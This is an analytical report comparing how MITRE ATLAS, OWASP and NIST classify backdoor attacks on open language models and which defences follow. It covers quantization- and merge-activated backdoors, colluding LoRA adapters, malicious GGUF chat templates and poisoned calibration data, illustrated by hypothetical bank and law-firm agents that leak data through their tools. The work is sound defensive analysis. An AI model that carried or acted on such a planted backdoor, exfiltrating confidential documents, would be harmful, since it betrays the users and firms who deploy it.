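Suppose a bank downloads an open model, quantizes it and uses it as an agent that can make payments. An attacker has prepared the model so that the quantized copy leaks account details, much as in Liu and Yan's simulated banking task. An analyst could record the attack like this:

| What happens | ATLAS technique | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker downloads a popular open model | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001) | Demonstrated |
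| The attacker alters its weights | Manipulate AI Model: Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Demonstrated |
| The attacker quantizes a private copy to check that the attack works | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Demonstrated |
| The attacker uploads the full-precision model | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001) | Realized |
| The bank downloads it | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Realized |
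| The bank quantizes and runs it | User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | Realized |
| The agent sends account details to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Realized |

Poisoning and supply-chain compromise both appear, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them.

The supply-chain entry, AML.T0010.003, concerns victims who download an open model, most commonly to fine-tune it. MITRE says an attacker can compromise the model file with ordinary malware or "through some adversarial AI techniques", a phrase broad enough to cover any harmful change to the weights.

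Manipulate AI Model has four sub-techniques, one for each part of a model that an attacker might change. Poison AI Model covers the weights, and Modify AI Model Architecture covers added or removed layers and processing steps. Embed Malware covers executable code hidden in the file. Modify Prompt Construction Logic covers chat templates and similar settings. ATLAS therefore classifies a backdoor in the weights separately from malicious code, a distinction that OWASP's wording tends to blur.

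Unsafe AI Artifacts covers the victim's part in the attack. An artifact is a model, dataset or other file that goes into an AI system. The entry falls under User Execution, which covers attacks that depend on the victim doing something. A quantization-activated attack fits there because the victim triggers it by compressing the model. But MITRE lists the victim's actions as loading the artifact, starting the software that runs it, sending it a request or otherwise causing its bundled logic to run. It does not mention compressing a model or merging it with another.

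None of the seven entries in the table records that the bank quantized the model. A model that leaked account details at full precision would produce the same seven entries, so the analyst would have to describe the difference in a note.

### The revisions of 31 July 2026

*Manipulate AI Model*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, still has the earlier definition of AML.T0018. The definition describes an attacker who directly manipulates a model to change its behaviour or introduce malicious code, and its examples are changed weights, changed architecture and embedded malware. It doesn't mention harm that appears only under certain conditions.

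The July definition adds bundled components, such as the logic that constructs prompts. MITRE now also warns that a manipulated model may behave as expected under ordinary conditions and misbehave only for "selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions".

MITRE doesn't define what counts as a deployment condition, but running a model at 4 bits instead of 16 could reasonably be one. The wording fits best when software quantizes the weights while loading them, as it can with LLM.int8() or NF4, because the same file then behaves well at full precision and badly at lower precision. It fits less well when somebody makes a separate GGUF file, because the harm appears only in that copy and not in the file the attacker manipulated.

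A merge-activated attack fits the phrase even less well, because the harmful weights first exist in the merged model, which someone other than the attacker assembled, possibly long before anyone deployed it.

The revision gives defenders a reason to distrust a clean test result if the model was tested under different conditions from those in which it will run. It doesn't raise the level of coverage for any of these attacks, because the older text already included changes to the weights and the new text still doesn't mention compression or merging.

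MITRE revised Unsafe AI Artifacts on the same day. According to the current text, an artifact can do harm without exploiting a software vulnerability, by using "functionality intentionally supported by an AI runtime", the software that runs a model. The possible effects include changes to a model's outputs, its safety behaviour and an agent's actions. Runtimes intentionally support quantizing weights and loading adapters, so Unsafe AI Artifacts is arguably the closest match in ATLAS for attacks that exploit these functions.

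The technique is now broader than Execution, the tactic that contains it. MITRE defines Execution as running attacker-controlled code on a local or remote system, but a file of malicious weights need not contain any such code. MITRE last changed that definition in April 2025.

### Does Poison AI Model fit?

Under Poison AI Model, an attacker manipulates a model's weights to change its behaviour or performance. MITRE includes direct changes to the weights, training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning and other interference with training. ATLAS therefore classifies what OWASP calls direct tampering as poisoning, including the PoisonGPT case. MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, the D3FEND copy of this entry, has the same text as release 2026.07. The warning about deployment conditions appears only in the parent entry, so a reader who goes straight to the sub-technique will miss it.

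A quantization-activated attack matches the methods in MITRE's definition, because the attacker fine-tunes the model or edits its weights directly. The result of the attack matches less well. MITRE's examples are changes limited to certain categories, topics, concepts or facts, which depend on what the user asks and not on the precision of the weights. The definition's general wording covers the attack and its counterpart that uses pruning.

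An adapter fits the definition if the attacker merges it into a base model and uploads the result, because the attacker has then changed the model's weights. If the adapter remains a separate file, the victim's software makes the change when it runs the model. This case also fits if the adapter itself counts as a model, but MITRE doesn't address whether it does. The wording about targeted topics fits Red Hat's demonstration well, because that adapter acted only on requests involving confidential drug data.

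How well ATLAS covers merging attacks depends on where the harm first appears. In BadMerging and Merge Hijacking, the contributed model already contains a working backdoor, so it is poisoned in the ordinary sense. In TrojanMerge, the attacker directly changes the weights of two models, but the large change in behaviour appears only when somebody averages them. An analyst could record Poison AI Model twice, but the entry would not show that the two models belong together or that neither achieves the attacker's purpose alone.

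Some of these attacks also need a trigger in the input. MITRE covers this with the sub-technique Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004), which an attacker uses together with Poison AI Model. It lists only predictive AI as the affected platform, so by that listing it fits the image patch in *BadMerging* but not the trigger phrase that SMOKE uses against language models. LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065), which covers prompts designed to get past a model's defences, is a looser match for that phrase.

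Poisoned calibration data is a borderline case in ATLAS too. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) covers only data for training or fine-tuning. The supply-chain sub-technique for data (AML.T0010.002) can cover calibration text from an outside source. If the text was altered inside the company, an analyst would have to rely on the general wording of Manipulate AI Model.

An attack may also need an entry for what the attacker gains. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* describes the theft of memorised personal details. MITRE's entry for this is LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057), in which an attacker writes prompts to extract sensitive information, including information from training data. Poison AI Model can cover the preparation of the malicious model.

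The last row of the banking example shows a similar gap. In AML.T0086, MITRE explains that an attacker can make an agent's legitimate tool leak data through prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model reads), or that the tool itself may be malicious. In the banking example and in Red Hat's demonstration, the tool is legitimate and nobody injects a prompt, because the instruction to leak data is already in the model's weights. The technique's broad opening sentence covers this case, but the explanation that follows does not.

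### Adapters as a way to jailbreak a model

LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) is the only technique that mentions adapters. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safety training should prevent, usually through a cleverly worded prompt. MITRE also counts changes to the model itself as jailbreaks, including fine-tuning that reduces refusals, targeted editing of the weights and "addition of adapters". For adapters, MITRE cites a paper on using LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B.

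ATLAS names adapters that remove refusals, but the entry mainly concerns attackers who modify a model to get forbidden answers for themselves or who share an openly uncensored version. If someone tricks a company into installing such an adapter, the analyst would also need the publishing and supply-chain techniques to record how it arrived.

Loading both adapters in *Colluding LoRA* removes refusals, so their combined effect fits the jailbreak entry. MITRE doesn't mention that each adapter might be harmless alone, so only general wording covers that feature of the attack. An adapter that emails confidential data to a stranger fits the jailbreak entry poorly, because the attacker isn't trying to get an answer the model would refuse to give.

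### What a word search finds

The words "quantization" and "pruning" do not appear in any of the techniques or mitigations in ATLAS release 2026.07. "Compression" appears only in reference to a way of cleaning up a suspicious input before a model reads it. "Merging" appears once, in the title of a paper on training models to follow human preferences. MITRE cites that paper under a mitigation, as an example of how to make an agent safer.

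ATLAS comes closest to quantization with a remark in its hardware supply-chain entry that models may be "optimized to operate on CPUs". Developers often quantize models for that purpose, but the entry covers attackers who disrupt or manipulate the supply of chips and devices.

These results could soon be out of date. Version 5.0.0 of the data, from September 2025, had 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Release 2026.07 has 101. When checking a later release, it is safer to use the date on each entry than the one in the file header, because the header of the July file still gives 27 May 2026 as the date of the last change.

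### Malicious chat templates in GGUF files

A search for "GGUF" leads to Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), which MITRE added on 31 July 2026. This entry covers chat templates, built-in instructions, tokenizer settings and the format in which an agent calls its tools, but not quantization.

A chat template is often a short program that can contain conditions, and the runtime applies it each time the user sends a message. If x is the conversation, T the template and M the model, then

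reply = M(T(x))

A quantization-activated attack depends on changes to M. In a template attack, the attacker replaces T and leaves M alone.

For example, a malicious template could check whether a message contains "login page" and, if so, add an instruction telling the model to include a script from the attacker's website. The user sees the original request and plausible code, but not the added instruction. Other messages go through unchanged, so ordinary tests would probably not detect the attack.

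This attack needs no training and works at any precision. An attacker can take an honest volunteer's GGUF file, change the template and upload the file again with the same weights, so comparing the weights with the original would find no difference. The attacker could also put the template in a full-precision release, since conversion tools commonly copy it into the GGUF file. An honest volunteer who converts the release could then spread the harm unknowingly, as with a quantization-activated attack.

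The attack has limits that a backdoor in the weights does not. It works only if the runtime uses the template in the file, so a user who supplies a trusted template avoids it. The model also has to obey the added instruction, which its safety training may lead it to refuse. Finally, a reviewer can read the template's text and find a suspicious condition, whereas nobody can read a backdoor directly from billions of weights.

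MITRE grades the technique's maturity as Demonstrated but lists no references for it. In a related case study, Rules File Backdoor, researchers at Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in the files that configure two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The assistants could then insert backdoors or vulnerabilities into the code they wrote. The instructions were in an assistant's settings rather than a model file, but both attacks rely on a model following text that its user cannot easily see.

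ATLAS has a new entry that names malicious chat templates. It doesn't cover attacks activated by quantization, because MITRE describes it as a way to manipulate output "without changing model weights". GGUF files can contain chat templates, so a reader who equates GGUF with quantization could easily think the entry covers those attacks too.

### Publishing, updating and impersonating models

Another July addition, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), covers attackers who share malicious datasets, models or agent tools. Its sub-technique for models includes both new models and altered versions of legitimate ones. An attacker who uploads a model designed for an attack through quantization or merging fits this description. MITRE doesn't list adapters as a separate kind of artifact, so an adapter has to count as a model here too.

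In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), an attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. MITRE points out that organisations often examine a component more closely when they first choose it than when they update it. A case study describes an impostor who published a tool for sending email through the Postmark service. After the tool passed 1,000 downloads a week, a new version secretly copied every email to the impostor.

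A rug pull would also work with an adapter. A quantization-activated attack doesn't need an update, so a company that refuses all updates would be safe from rug pulls but not from this attack.

Attackers can also make a malicious model look trustworthy. AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111) covers attackers who build up real downloads and a record of useful projects. *LoRATK*'s method would suit this well, since its backdoored adapters keep their useful skills. Masquerading (AML.T0074) now includes taking over a deleted or renamed account on a site such as Hugging Face, so that software still using the old address downloads the attacker's files.

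Masquerading also comes closest to describing how these models pass safety tests. Its entry begins with attackers making their files look harmless to users or security tools, which fits a model that behaves well until somebody quantizes or merges it. But the rest of the entry covers misleading names, locations and file types. Corrupt AI Model (AML.T0076) covers files that an attacker deliberately damages to defeat malware scanners. Neither technique covers weights arranged so that a behavioural test gives the wrong result.

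### Case studies and maturity grades

MITRE supports its techniques with case studies, each of which it labels either an exercise or an incident. The summaries of the 58 studies numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0057 do not describe any attack through quantization, merging or adapters. Several do concern altered models:

- In one exercise, a researcher created false company accounts on Hugging Face. Employees joined them and uploaded models, which the researcher could have replaced with malicious versions.
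- Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 exposed private registries of software containers, about 70% of which allowed outsiders to make changes. They held over 1,000 different AI models. MITRE titles this study "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack", combining two of the labels that other frameworks treat separately.
- In an incident reported by ReversingLabs, another security company, models on Hugging Face contained malware that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. The attackers had damaged the files so that the site's scanner failed to flag them.

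The maturity grades, which MITRE introduced in version 5.0.0, reflect this kind of evidence. MITRE grades a technique as Feasible if it has been shown to work "in a research or academic setting", Demonstrated if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and Realized if attackers have used it in a real incident.

ATLAS grades each technique as a whole, not each attack that fits it. It grades Manipulate AI Model and its sub-technique for embedded malware as Realized, but Poison AI Model as only Demonstrated. If quantization-activated and merge-activated attacks had their own entries, the published experiments on them would support a grade of Feasible. Recording one of these attacks under Manipulate AI Model could therefore give the false impression that criminals already use it.

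Filtering by these grades can also hide an attack. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS techniques can now be filtered by maturity. A defender who selects only Realized techniques will see Embed Malware but not Poison AI Model or Modify Prompt Construction Logic, the entries closest to malicious weights and malicious templates, respectively.

Exercises can raise a technique's grade. MITRE (2026) describes early work on scripts that let defenders rehearse attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios involve prompt injection against company chatbots. A team rehearsing the bank's case would have to prepare its own malicious model, publish it to a private test site and quantize it there.

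## Do the three frameworks agree on the same model, and does the label change the defence?

All three frameworks cover the case where a company downloads a backdoored model from someone else. They differ more over how the backdoor got into the model and what harm it does. A security team can end up with a different list of defences depending on which label it starts from.

### A law firm downloads a model

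Suppose a law firm wants an assistant that summarises contracts and can send email. An attacker wants early news of any deal involving a company called Norvane. The attacker trains a LoRA adapter on good contract summaries, mixed with examples in which the model emails an outside address a copy of any contract that mentions Norvane. The attacker then publishes it as an adapter for legal work.

An honest volunteer likes the summaries, merges the adapter into a trusted base model, converts the result to a 4-bit GGUF file and uploads it. The law firm downloads that file. The merged model leaks Norvane contracts at 16 bits as well as at 4, so quantization does not activate this attack.

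The table gives the closest entry for each step and its level of coverage. An entry that fits a step but doesn't mention an important part of it, such as the adapter, counts as general wording.

| Step | Top 10 (2025) | AI 100-2 (2025) | ATLAS 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker trains the adapter on poisoned examples | LLM04, general wording | NISTAML.023, general wording | AML.T0018.000, general wording |
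| The attacker publishes the adapter | LLM03, named | NISTAML.051, general wording | AML.T0115.001, general wording |
| The volunteer merges it into the base model | LLM03, named | NISTAML.05, general wording | AML.T0010.003, general wording |
| The volunteer quantizes the merged model | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| The firm downloads and runs the file | LLM03, named | NISTAML.051, named | AML.T0010.003 and AML.T0011.000, named |
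| A contract that mentions Norvane sets off the leak | LLM04, described | NISTAML.023, named | AML.T0086, general wording |

The merge is the hardest step to classify. NIST (2025) has no class for merging, but its supply-chain heading, NISTAML.05, includes the adaptation of models from third parties. MITRE ATLAS classifies what adversaries do, and the volunteer who merged the models is not an adversary. Under the closest ATLAS entry, the volunteer is instead the first victim, who obtained a compromised model and built on it.

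The classification would change if the attacker had designed the model to leak only after quantization. The attacker would merge the adapter, adjust the full-precision weights and upload the result, and the volunteer would only quantize it. Quantization would then be part of the attack. AI 100-2 describes this kind of attack but gives it no number, and the other two frameworks cover it only in general terms. If the quantized model leaked every contract, whether or not it mentioned Norvane, NISTAML.023 would no longer fit, because NIST defines a backdoor as responding to a pattern in the input.

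### Differences in wording

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "poisoning". If the attacker had calculated the adapter's weights directly instead of training them, OWASP would call that direct tampering, MITRE poisoning, and NIST model poisoning. Analysts using the three frameworks would still agree on what the attacker changed and how the file reached the firm.

The frameworks also divide the case into different numbers of categories because they sort by different criteria. OWASP sorts by risk to an application, so one entry, LLM03, can cover everything from the adapter's publication to the firm's download. ATLAS sorts by action, so it has three separate techniques for publishing, supply-chain compromise and running the file. NIST sorts partly by the attacker's goal and capabilities, so it has one class for the malicious model and another for the backdoor inside it.

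### Differences in the record

The choice of label sometimes affects whether an incident is counted as a real attack. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, Mithril Security edited a model to give a false answer about the Moon landing. OWASP calls this "an actual attack", while MITRE records it as an exercise by researchers.

Two analysts at the law firm could also classify the incident differently within the same framework. One starts with the downloaded file and records a supply-chain incident (LLM03). The other starts with the leaked contract, notices that the assistant could email anyone, and records excessive agency (LLM06). Both labels are correct, but the first analyst will look for a better way to choose models, while the second will restrict the email tool.

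The firm may never be able to tell from the GGUF file whether poisoned training data caused the backdoor, so an analyst using OWASP's list may have to leave out LLM04, while one using ATLAS can record Poison AI Model either way.

The attacker's goal is hard to classify under AI 100-2. The attacker wants confidential documents, which suggests a privacy class, but NIST discusses data extraction (NISTAML.038) among attacks in which the attacker types prompts into the system. Here the firm's own staff supply the contract, and the attacker never queries the assistant. One analyst might use the privacy class despite this difference. Another might record only the backdoor, which the index lists under integrity, and any count of privacy attacks would then omit the theft.

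An ATLAS record also depends on what the volunteer knew, even though the firm's file is the same either way. If the volunteer knew about the backdoor, uploading the GGUF file was a second instance of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts. If not, the upload was a mistake and has no technique of its own.

### How the ATLAS label changes the defence

MITRE links each defence, which it calls a mitigation, to the techniques it can help against. The links differ even between entries that describe the same malicious model. The table shows the main links for the law firm's case.

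| ATLAS entry | Signing or checksums | Component inventory | Malware scan | Behaviour test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Its sub-technique for models (AML.T0010.003) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
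| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An analyst who records only that the firm ran an unsafe artifact will find six mitigations: signing, checksums, inventories, scanning, training for users and limits on which software libraries a file can load. None of them tests how the model behaves. An analyst who records the technique Manipulate AI Model will find a behaviour test but no inventory. The firm needs both the test and the inventory, so it should look up every technique in the case and combine the lists.

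Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), the entry that mentions GGUF, has no linked mitigations. An analyst who suspects that a GGUF file's chat template has been modified has to look for mitigations in the parent entry, Manipulate AI Model.

OWASP gives one list of ten preventive measures for the whole supply-chain entry, so the firm gets the same advice whether it blames the adapter, the merge or the finished model. The firm then has to work out which measures apply. Encrypting models on phones and auditing software licences, for instance, would not help here.

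NIST gives its advice on data poisoning and model poisoning in one section of AI 100-2, with more in the closing chapter. It says the taxonomy deliberately does not cover how organisations should weigh these risks when deciding what to build or use. The firm can therefore find possible defences in AI 100-2, but not a rule for deciding whether the file is safe enough.

### Signatures and hashes

OWASP recommends using models only from verifiable sources and checking them with signatures and file hashes. In the law firm's case, every signature could be valid. The developer signs the base model, the attacker signs the adapter and the volunteer signs the GGUF file. The firm can confirm that the volunteer published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the backdoor was already there when the volunteer signed.

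MITRE states this limit itself, describing signing as a guarantee that nobody manipulated the model after signing. That guarantee is still useful because it would reveal that someone had replaced the GGUF file on the download site, unless they had also stolen the volunteer's signing key.

A hash can do more if the volunteer publishes the full recipe. The GGUF file contains

Q(W + (α/r)BA)

where W is the base model, (α/r)BA is the adapter's contribution and Q is the quantizer. If the firm has the same base, adapter, settings and software version, it can repeat the merge and the quantization and compare its own file's hash with the volunteer's. A match would show that the volunteer added nothing else, provided that the software always produces the same output from the same input. The firm would still have to decide whether to trust the adapter.

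Checking a model's name is less secure than checking its hash. In a case study recorded by MITRE, the security team Unit 42 found that cloud catalogues, source code, documentation and example notebooks referred to Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The team registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a malicious model under the original model's name. Software that requests the model by name could then have received the malicious file, but software that checks a stored hash would have rejected it.

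Red Hat recommends the same precaution for adapters. A company should store approved copies in a private registry and refer to them by hash, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different file. If the law firm had done this with the GGUF file, it would have been protected from later changes, but the stored copy would still have contained the backdoor.

### Component inventories

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and an AI bill of materials does the same for a model and its data. OWASP calls AI inventories an emerging area and suggests starting with its own format, CycloneDX. MITRE says such an inventory can speed up the response to a reported vulnerability.

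In the law firm's case, a good inventory would list the base model, the adapter, the merge settings and the quantizer. It would not reveal the backdoor, but if a researcher exposed the adapter six months later, the firm could find out within minutes that its assistant contained that adapter. Without an inventory, the firm might read the warning and conclude it was safe because it had never downloaded an adapter.

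The firm depends on the volunteer for most of this information. If the volunteer had uploaded the merged model at full precision, the firm could subtract the trusted base from it:

W′ − W = (α/r)BA

For an adapter of rank 16, the difference in each large matrix would have rank 16 at most, apart from small numerical errors. That low rank is a clear sign that someone merged a LoRA adapter. With the 4-bit file, the subtraction also leaves a rounding error in nearly every weight, which can hide the pattern, although a large enough change might still stand out. Neither calculation would show what the adapter does.

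An inventory can also be wrong. MITRE advises developers to sign the parts of an inventory that track where models and data came from. Signing stops others from altering those parts but doesn't make the original entries true. Red Hat wants the signed record for an adapter to include who trained it, on which base model and on what data. An attacker who trains the adapter could fill in every field and leave out the poisoned examples.

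### Malware scans and supplier checks

A malware scanner would find nothing wrong with the law firm's file, because the backdoor is in the weights, not in executable code. NIST says that scanning helps with some supply-chain risks but that poisoned models need new detection methods.

OWASP also recommends vetting suppliers and monitoring shared model development environments. Vetting would not have helped, because the volunteer was honest and may have had an excellent record. Monitoring would have helped only if someone had been watching for malicious adapters wherever the merge took place, which could have been on the volunteer's home computer. OWASP's example tool is a scanner for Hugging Face's file conversion bot, which played no part in this case.

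### Testing the model's behaviour

OWASP recommends extensive red teaming of third-party models, particularly for the company's intended uses. It warns that a developer can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks. The law firm should therefore test the assistant on contracts, with the email tool connected to a harmless substitute that records every message.

Whether this works depends on the trigger. If Norvane appears in one contract in 2,000 and the firm tests 500 contracts at random, the chance of including at least one that mentions Norvane is

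1 − (1999/2000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. The firm would need roughly 6,000 contracts to raise the chance to 95%. A backdoor that reacted to a broad subject would be much easier to find. For adapters like the one in its drug-data demonstration, Red Hat suggests tests that include confidential-looking material and requests that should not make the model use any tools. A handful of those could expose an assistant that leaks every confidential document, but they would miss one that waits for Norvane.

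The firm also has to test the exact GGUF file it plans to use, because if the model leaks only after quantization, the full-precision model could pass all 6,000 tests.

OWASP's advice on red teaming doesn't mention numerical precision. In AI Red Team, a mitigation it added on 21 July 2026, MITRE tells companies to repeat their exercises after changes to a system, its components or its deployment environment. Quantizing a model is clearly such a change, though MITRE doesn't say so explicitly.

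"Red teaming" also means different things in the two frameworks. OWASP wants the company to attack the model it is considering. MITRE suggests, for Manipulate AI Model, that a red team try to modify or replace the company's own models, weights and adapters under controlled conditions. The law firm could, for example, put a model with a known backdoor through its approval process and see whether anybody stops it. That would only test the process. To test the volunteer's file, the firm would need a different mitigation, Validate AI Model, which includes checks for backdoor triggers and data leaks.

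MITRE also links the sub-technique for compromised models to ensembles, in which several different models do the same job. It describes ensembles as a defence for predictive AI, but the law firm could adapt the idea. An unrelated model given the same contract would be unlikely to email it to the attacker's address, so comparing the two models' proposed actions could expose the leak. Using a second model would roughly double the cost of running the assistant.

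### Looking for the backdoor inside the model

NIST mentions two other ways to detect backdoors. One is to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find the features that produce a backdoor. The other is to try to recognise and counteract triggers while the model is in use.

Both are difficult for the law firm. Its analysts don't know what behaviour to look for inside the model. Norvane is an ordinary company name that belongs in a contract, so a detector would have to notice the name's unusual effect on the model. In tests of the merge attack SMOKE, the detector BEAT did this well on merged models, but half of its test inputs contained the trigger. At the firm, one contract in 2,000 would contain it. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of normal contracts would raise about 20 false alarms for every real one.

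NIST is cautious about such tools, warning that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for comparing defences and that new defences often look powerful until somebody tries to break them. It also cites research by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that are undetectable in theory, but leaves open whether they are practical. A clean result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that the file is safe.

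### Treating the model as untrusted

NIST recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that attacker-controlled outputs do less damage. This is its most useful advice for the law firm because it works even if nobody finds the backdoor. The firm could let the assistant email staff freely but require a person to approve any other message. The assistant would still try to leak the Norvane contract, but the email system would not send it without that approval.

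This defence works equally well whether the harm came from an adapter, a merge or quantization, and whatever the analyst calls it. But restricting email would not help if the attacker had trained the model to leave an unfavourable clause out of its summaries. A lawyer would then have to compare the summary with the contract.

MITRE has similar defences, but it links most of them to what an agent does, not to where its model came from. For example, it links human approval to the technique for leaking data through an agent's tools (AML.T0086), but not to supply-chain compromise or model manipulation. It does link its guardrails mitigation, which also covers checks on an agent's actions, to supply-chain compromise, but that entry mentions only harmful code in the model's output. An analyst who stops after classifying the malicious file could easily miss the controls most likely to prevent the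 leak.

NIST specifically advises organisations to monitor the behaviour of quantized models continuously. The firm's email log would show a message to an unfamiliar address, perhaps the only visible sign of the attack. But with monitoring alone, the firm would discover the problem only after the first contract had left the firm.

### Links between the frameworks

The 2025 OWASP list includes a simple crosswalk to ATLAS, linking its supply-chain entry to AI Supply Chain Compromise and its poisoning entry to what is now Manipulate AI Model. These links connect whole categories, so a reader interested in malicious adapters gets the same ATLAS reference as one worried about an outdated Python package, with no mention of merging or quantization.

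The choice of link also affects which defences a reader finds. If the law firm started from OWASP's supply-chain entry, it would reach the general ATLAS technique, AML.T0010, which has no behaviour test, and would have to continue to the sub-technique for models to find one. The poisoning entry would lead it straight to a behaviour test.

MITRE cites OWASP's 2025 list for attacks that waste computing resources, and NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1) for red teaming. The ATLAS entries for compromised models, unsafe artifacts and model manipulation don't refer to either organization, so they don't direct readers to OWASP's passage on adapters or NIST's sentence on quantization.

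MITRE also links parts of ATLAS to its older framework, ATT&CK. Code signing, user training and restrictions on library loading all have ATT&CK counterparts, but Validate AI Model does not. A security team working from its existing ATT&CK controls would therefore find several defences that the law firm's backdoor can get past, and would have to add the behaviour test.

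## Which attacks does none of the three name?

None of the three frameworks names attacks that pruning or merging activates, adapters that do harm only in combination, or poisoned calibration data. None names the quantization-activated attack either, although NIST AI 100-2 describes it. Broad entries already cover most of these attacks, so it's debatable whether the attacks need their own entries.

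### The verdicts

This section excludes some related attacks because at least one framework names them. OWASP's examples of supply-chain risk include malicious LoRA adapters and attackers who use a shared merge to introduce vulnerabilities. MITRE has an entry for malicious chat templates and counts adding an adapter as one way to jailbreak a model. The table gives the verdicts for the remaining attacks.

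| Attack | Top 10 (2025) | AI 100-2 (2025) | ATLAS 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization-activated attack | General wording | Described | General wording |
| Pruning-activated attack | General wording | General wording | General wording |
| Merge-activated attack | General wording | General wording | General wording |
| Colluding adapters | General wording | General wording | General wording |
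| Calibration data poisoned by an outside supplier | General wording | General wording | General wording |
| Calibration data poisoned by an employee | Absent | Absent | General wording |

The quantization-activated attack is the borderline case because NIST describes it but gives it no attack number. An analyst can cite the passage but has no number to put in an incident record.

OWASP comes close to naming colluding adapters, since each of them is a malicious LoRA adapter. But OWASP's example is a single adapter that compromises the base model, whereas colluding adapters split the attack across files and compromise the model only when the user loads them together. In the drug-data demonstration described in Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), one adapter with 8.8 million weights, 1.75% of the model, contained the whole backdoor, so a company could have found it by testing that adapter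 with confidential material.

The only attack rated "absent" is an employee poisoning the calibration data. Calibration text falls outside OWASP's and NIST's definitions of data poisoning, and their supply-chain categories don't apply because no supplier is involved. ATLAS's Manipulate AI Model technique is broad enough to include the attack.

Both "absent" verdicts depend on treating calibration as separate from training. But GPTQ and SparseGPT use calibration text to adjust weights, which an analyst could call a light form of training. The poisoning definitions would then cover this attack. The evidence for it is the weakest in the table.

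OWASP's 2026 edition might change some of these verdicts. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a company that teaches hacking, the edition's supply-chain entry covers LoRA adapters and "conversion pipelines". But a warning about an insecure pipeline would not necessarily cover weights that an attacker prepared before conversion. HackerDNA's list of stages at which poisoning can happen includes fine-tuning, embedding creation and continuous learning, but not calibration.

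### What these attacks have in common

A tester who tries enough inputs can, in principle, find an ordinary backdoor, because the harmful behaviour is already in the file. In most of the attacks in the table, the harmful behaviour appears only after the model is changed between testing and use, so no number of tests on the original would reveal it. Similarly, two adapters can each pass every test on the base model but fail when used together.

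| Attack | What passes inspection | What completes the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization-activated or pruning-activated | The original model | Compressing it |
| Merge-activated | Each contributed model | Merging them |
| Colluding adapters | Each adapter, loaded alone | Loading them together |
| Poisoned calibration data | The original model, and perhaps the text | Compressing the model using the text |

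The victim or an honest volunteer usually completes the attack by doing something that people do to open models every day. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey of chat templates, counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The models included about 219,000 files from just over 2,500 accounts, or roughly 85 files per account, so many of those accounts are probably converting models that other people trained.

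Poisoning the calibration data is the only one of these attacks in which the original model really is harmless and the attacker never touches it. An inspector would have to find something wrong with the calibration text, which is often only a few hundred passages.

The attacks are sometimes easier to detect than this description implies. Three of the six models altered for TrojanMerge were noticeably less safe than their originals even before the merge.

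None of the frameworks has a category for harm that a later change to the model activates. OWASP comes closest, with an unexplained remark about merging and reviews. NIST classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, but these categories don't cover who completed the attack.

Attacks that rely on a victim compressing a model or combining two adapters would fit naturally as a new sub-technique of MITRE's User Execution, which already covers what victims do. Its four existing sub-techniques deal with unsafe AI artifacts, malicious software packages, poisoned agent tools and malicious links. The Defense Evasion tactic is a worse fit because MITRE defines it as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software", such as a malware detector. A company that asks a model 500 questions before approving it isn't using that kind of software.

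### The case for leaving them unnamed

Analysts can record these attacks under existing entries, and some of the best defences, such as human approval of outgoing emails, work however the attacker altered the model. Invicti quotes similar advice from OWASP's 2026 edition: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The system around the model should instead prevent serious damage when the model fails. A reader who follows that advice may have little use for a list of the ways weights can go wrong.

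Naming every variant would also make the frameworks harder to use. An attack could require quantization, pruning, model merging, loading several adapters, or any two of these, which makes ten possibilities. Each could work with or without a trigger phrase, which makes twenty. Researchers have not built all twenty, but if a framework added an entry for each new paper, the common attacks could soon be hard to find among the rare ones.

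These attacks also have no known victims. Security teams have limited time and already misjudge what goes wrong in practice. Invicti reports that practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote for the 2026 list, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. Adding attacks that have worked only in experiments could draw more attention away from the failures companies actually suffer.

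These are good reasons not to give each attack a prominent entry, but weaker ones for leaving out the feature the attacks share. Without a mention of that feature, a developer has no reason to suspect that compressing a model could invalidate an earlier test.

The frameworks also sometimes name narrow variants of attacks they already cover. One is slopsquatting, a type of malicious-package attack in which attackers register package names that coding assistants tend to invent, then wait for developers to install them. HackerDNA reports that OWASP's 2026 edition names it, and MITRE mentions it under AI Software, its supply-chain entry for software. The separate mention is useful because it gives developers a specific precaution, which is to check that a suggested package is the one they want.

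### The publishers' rules for new entries

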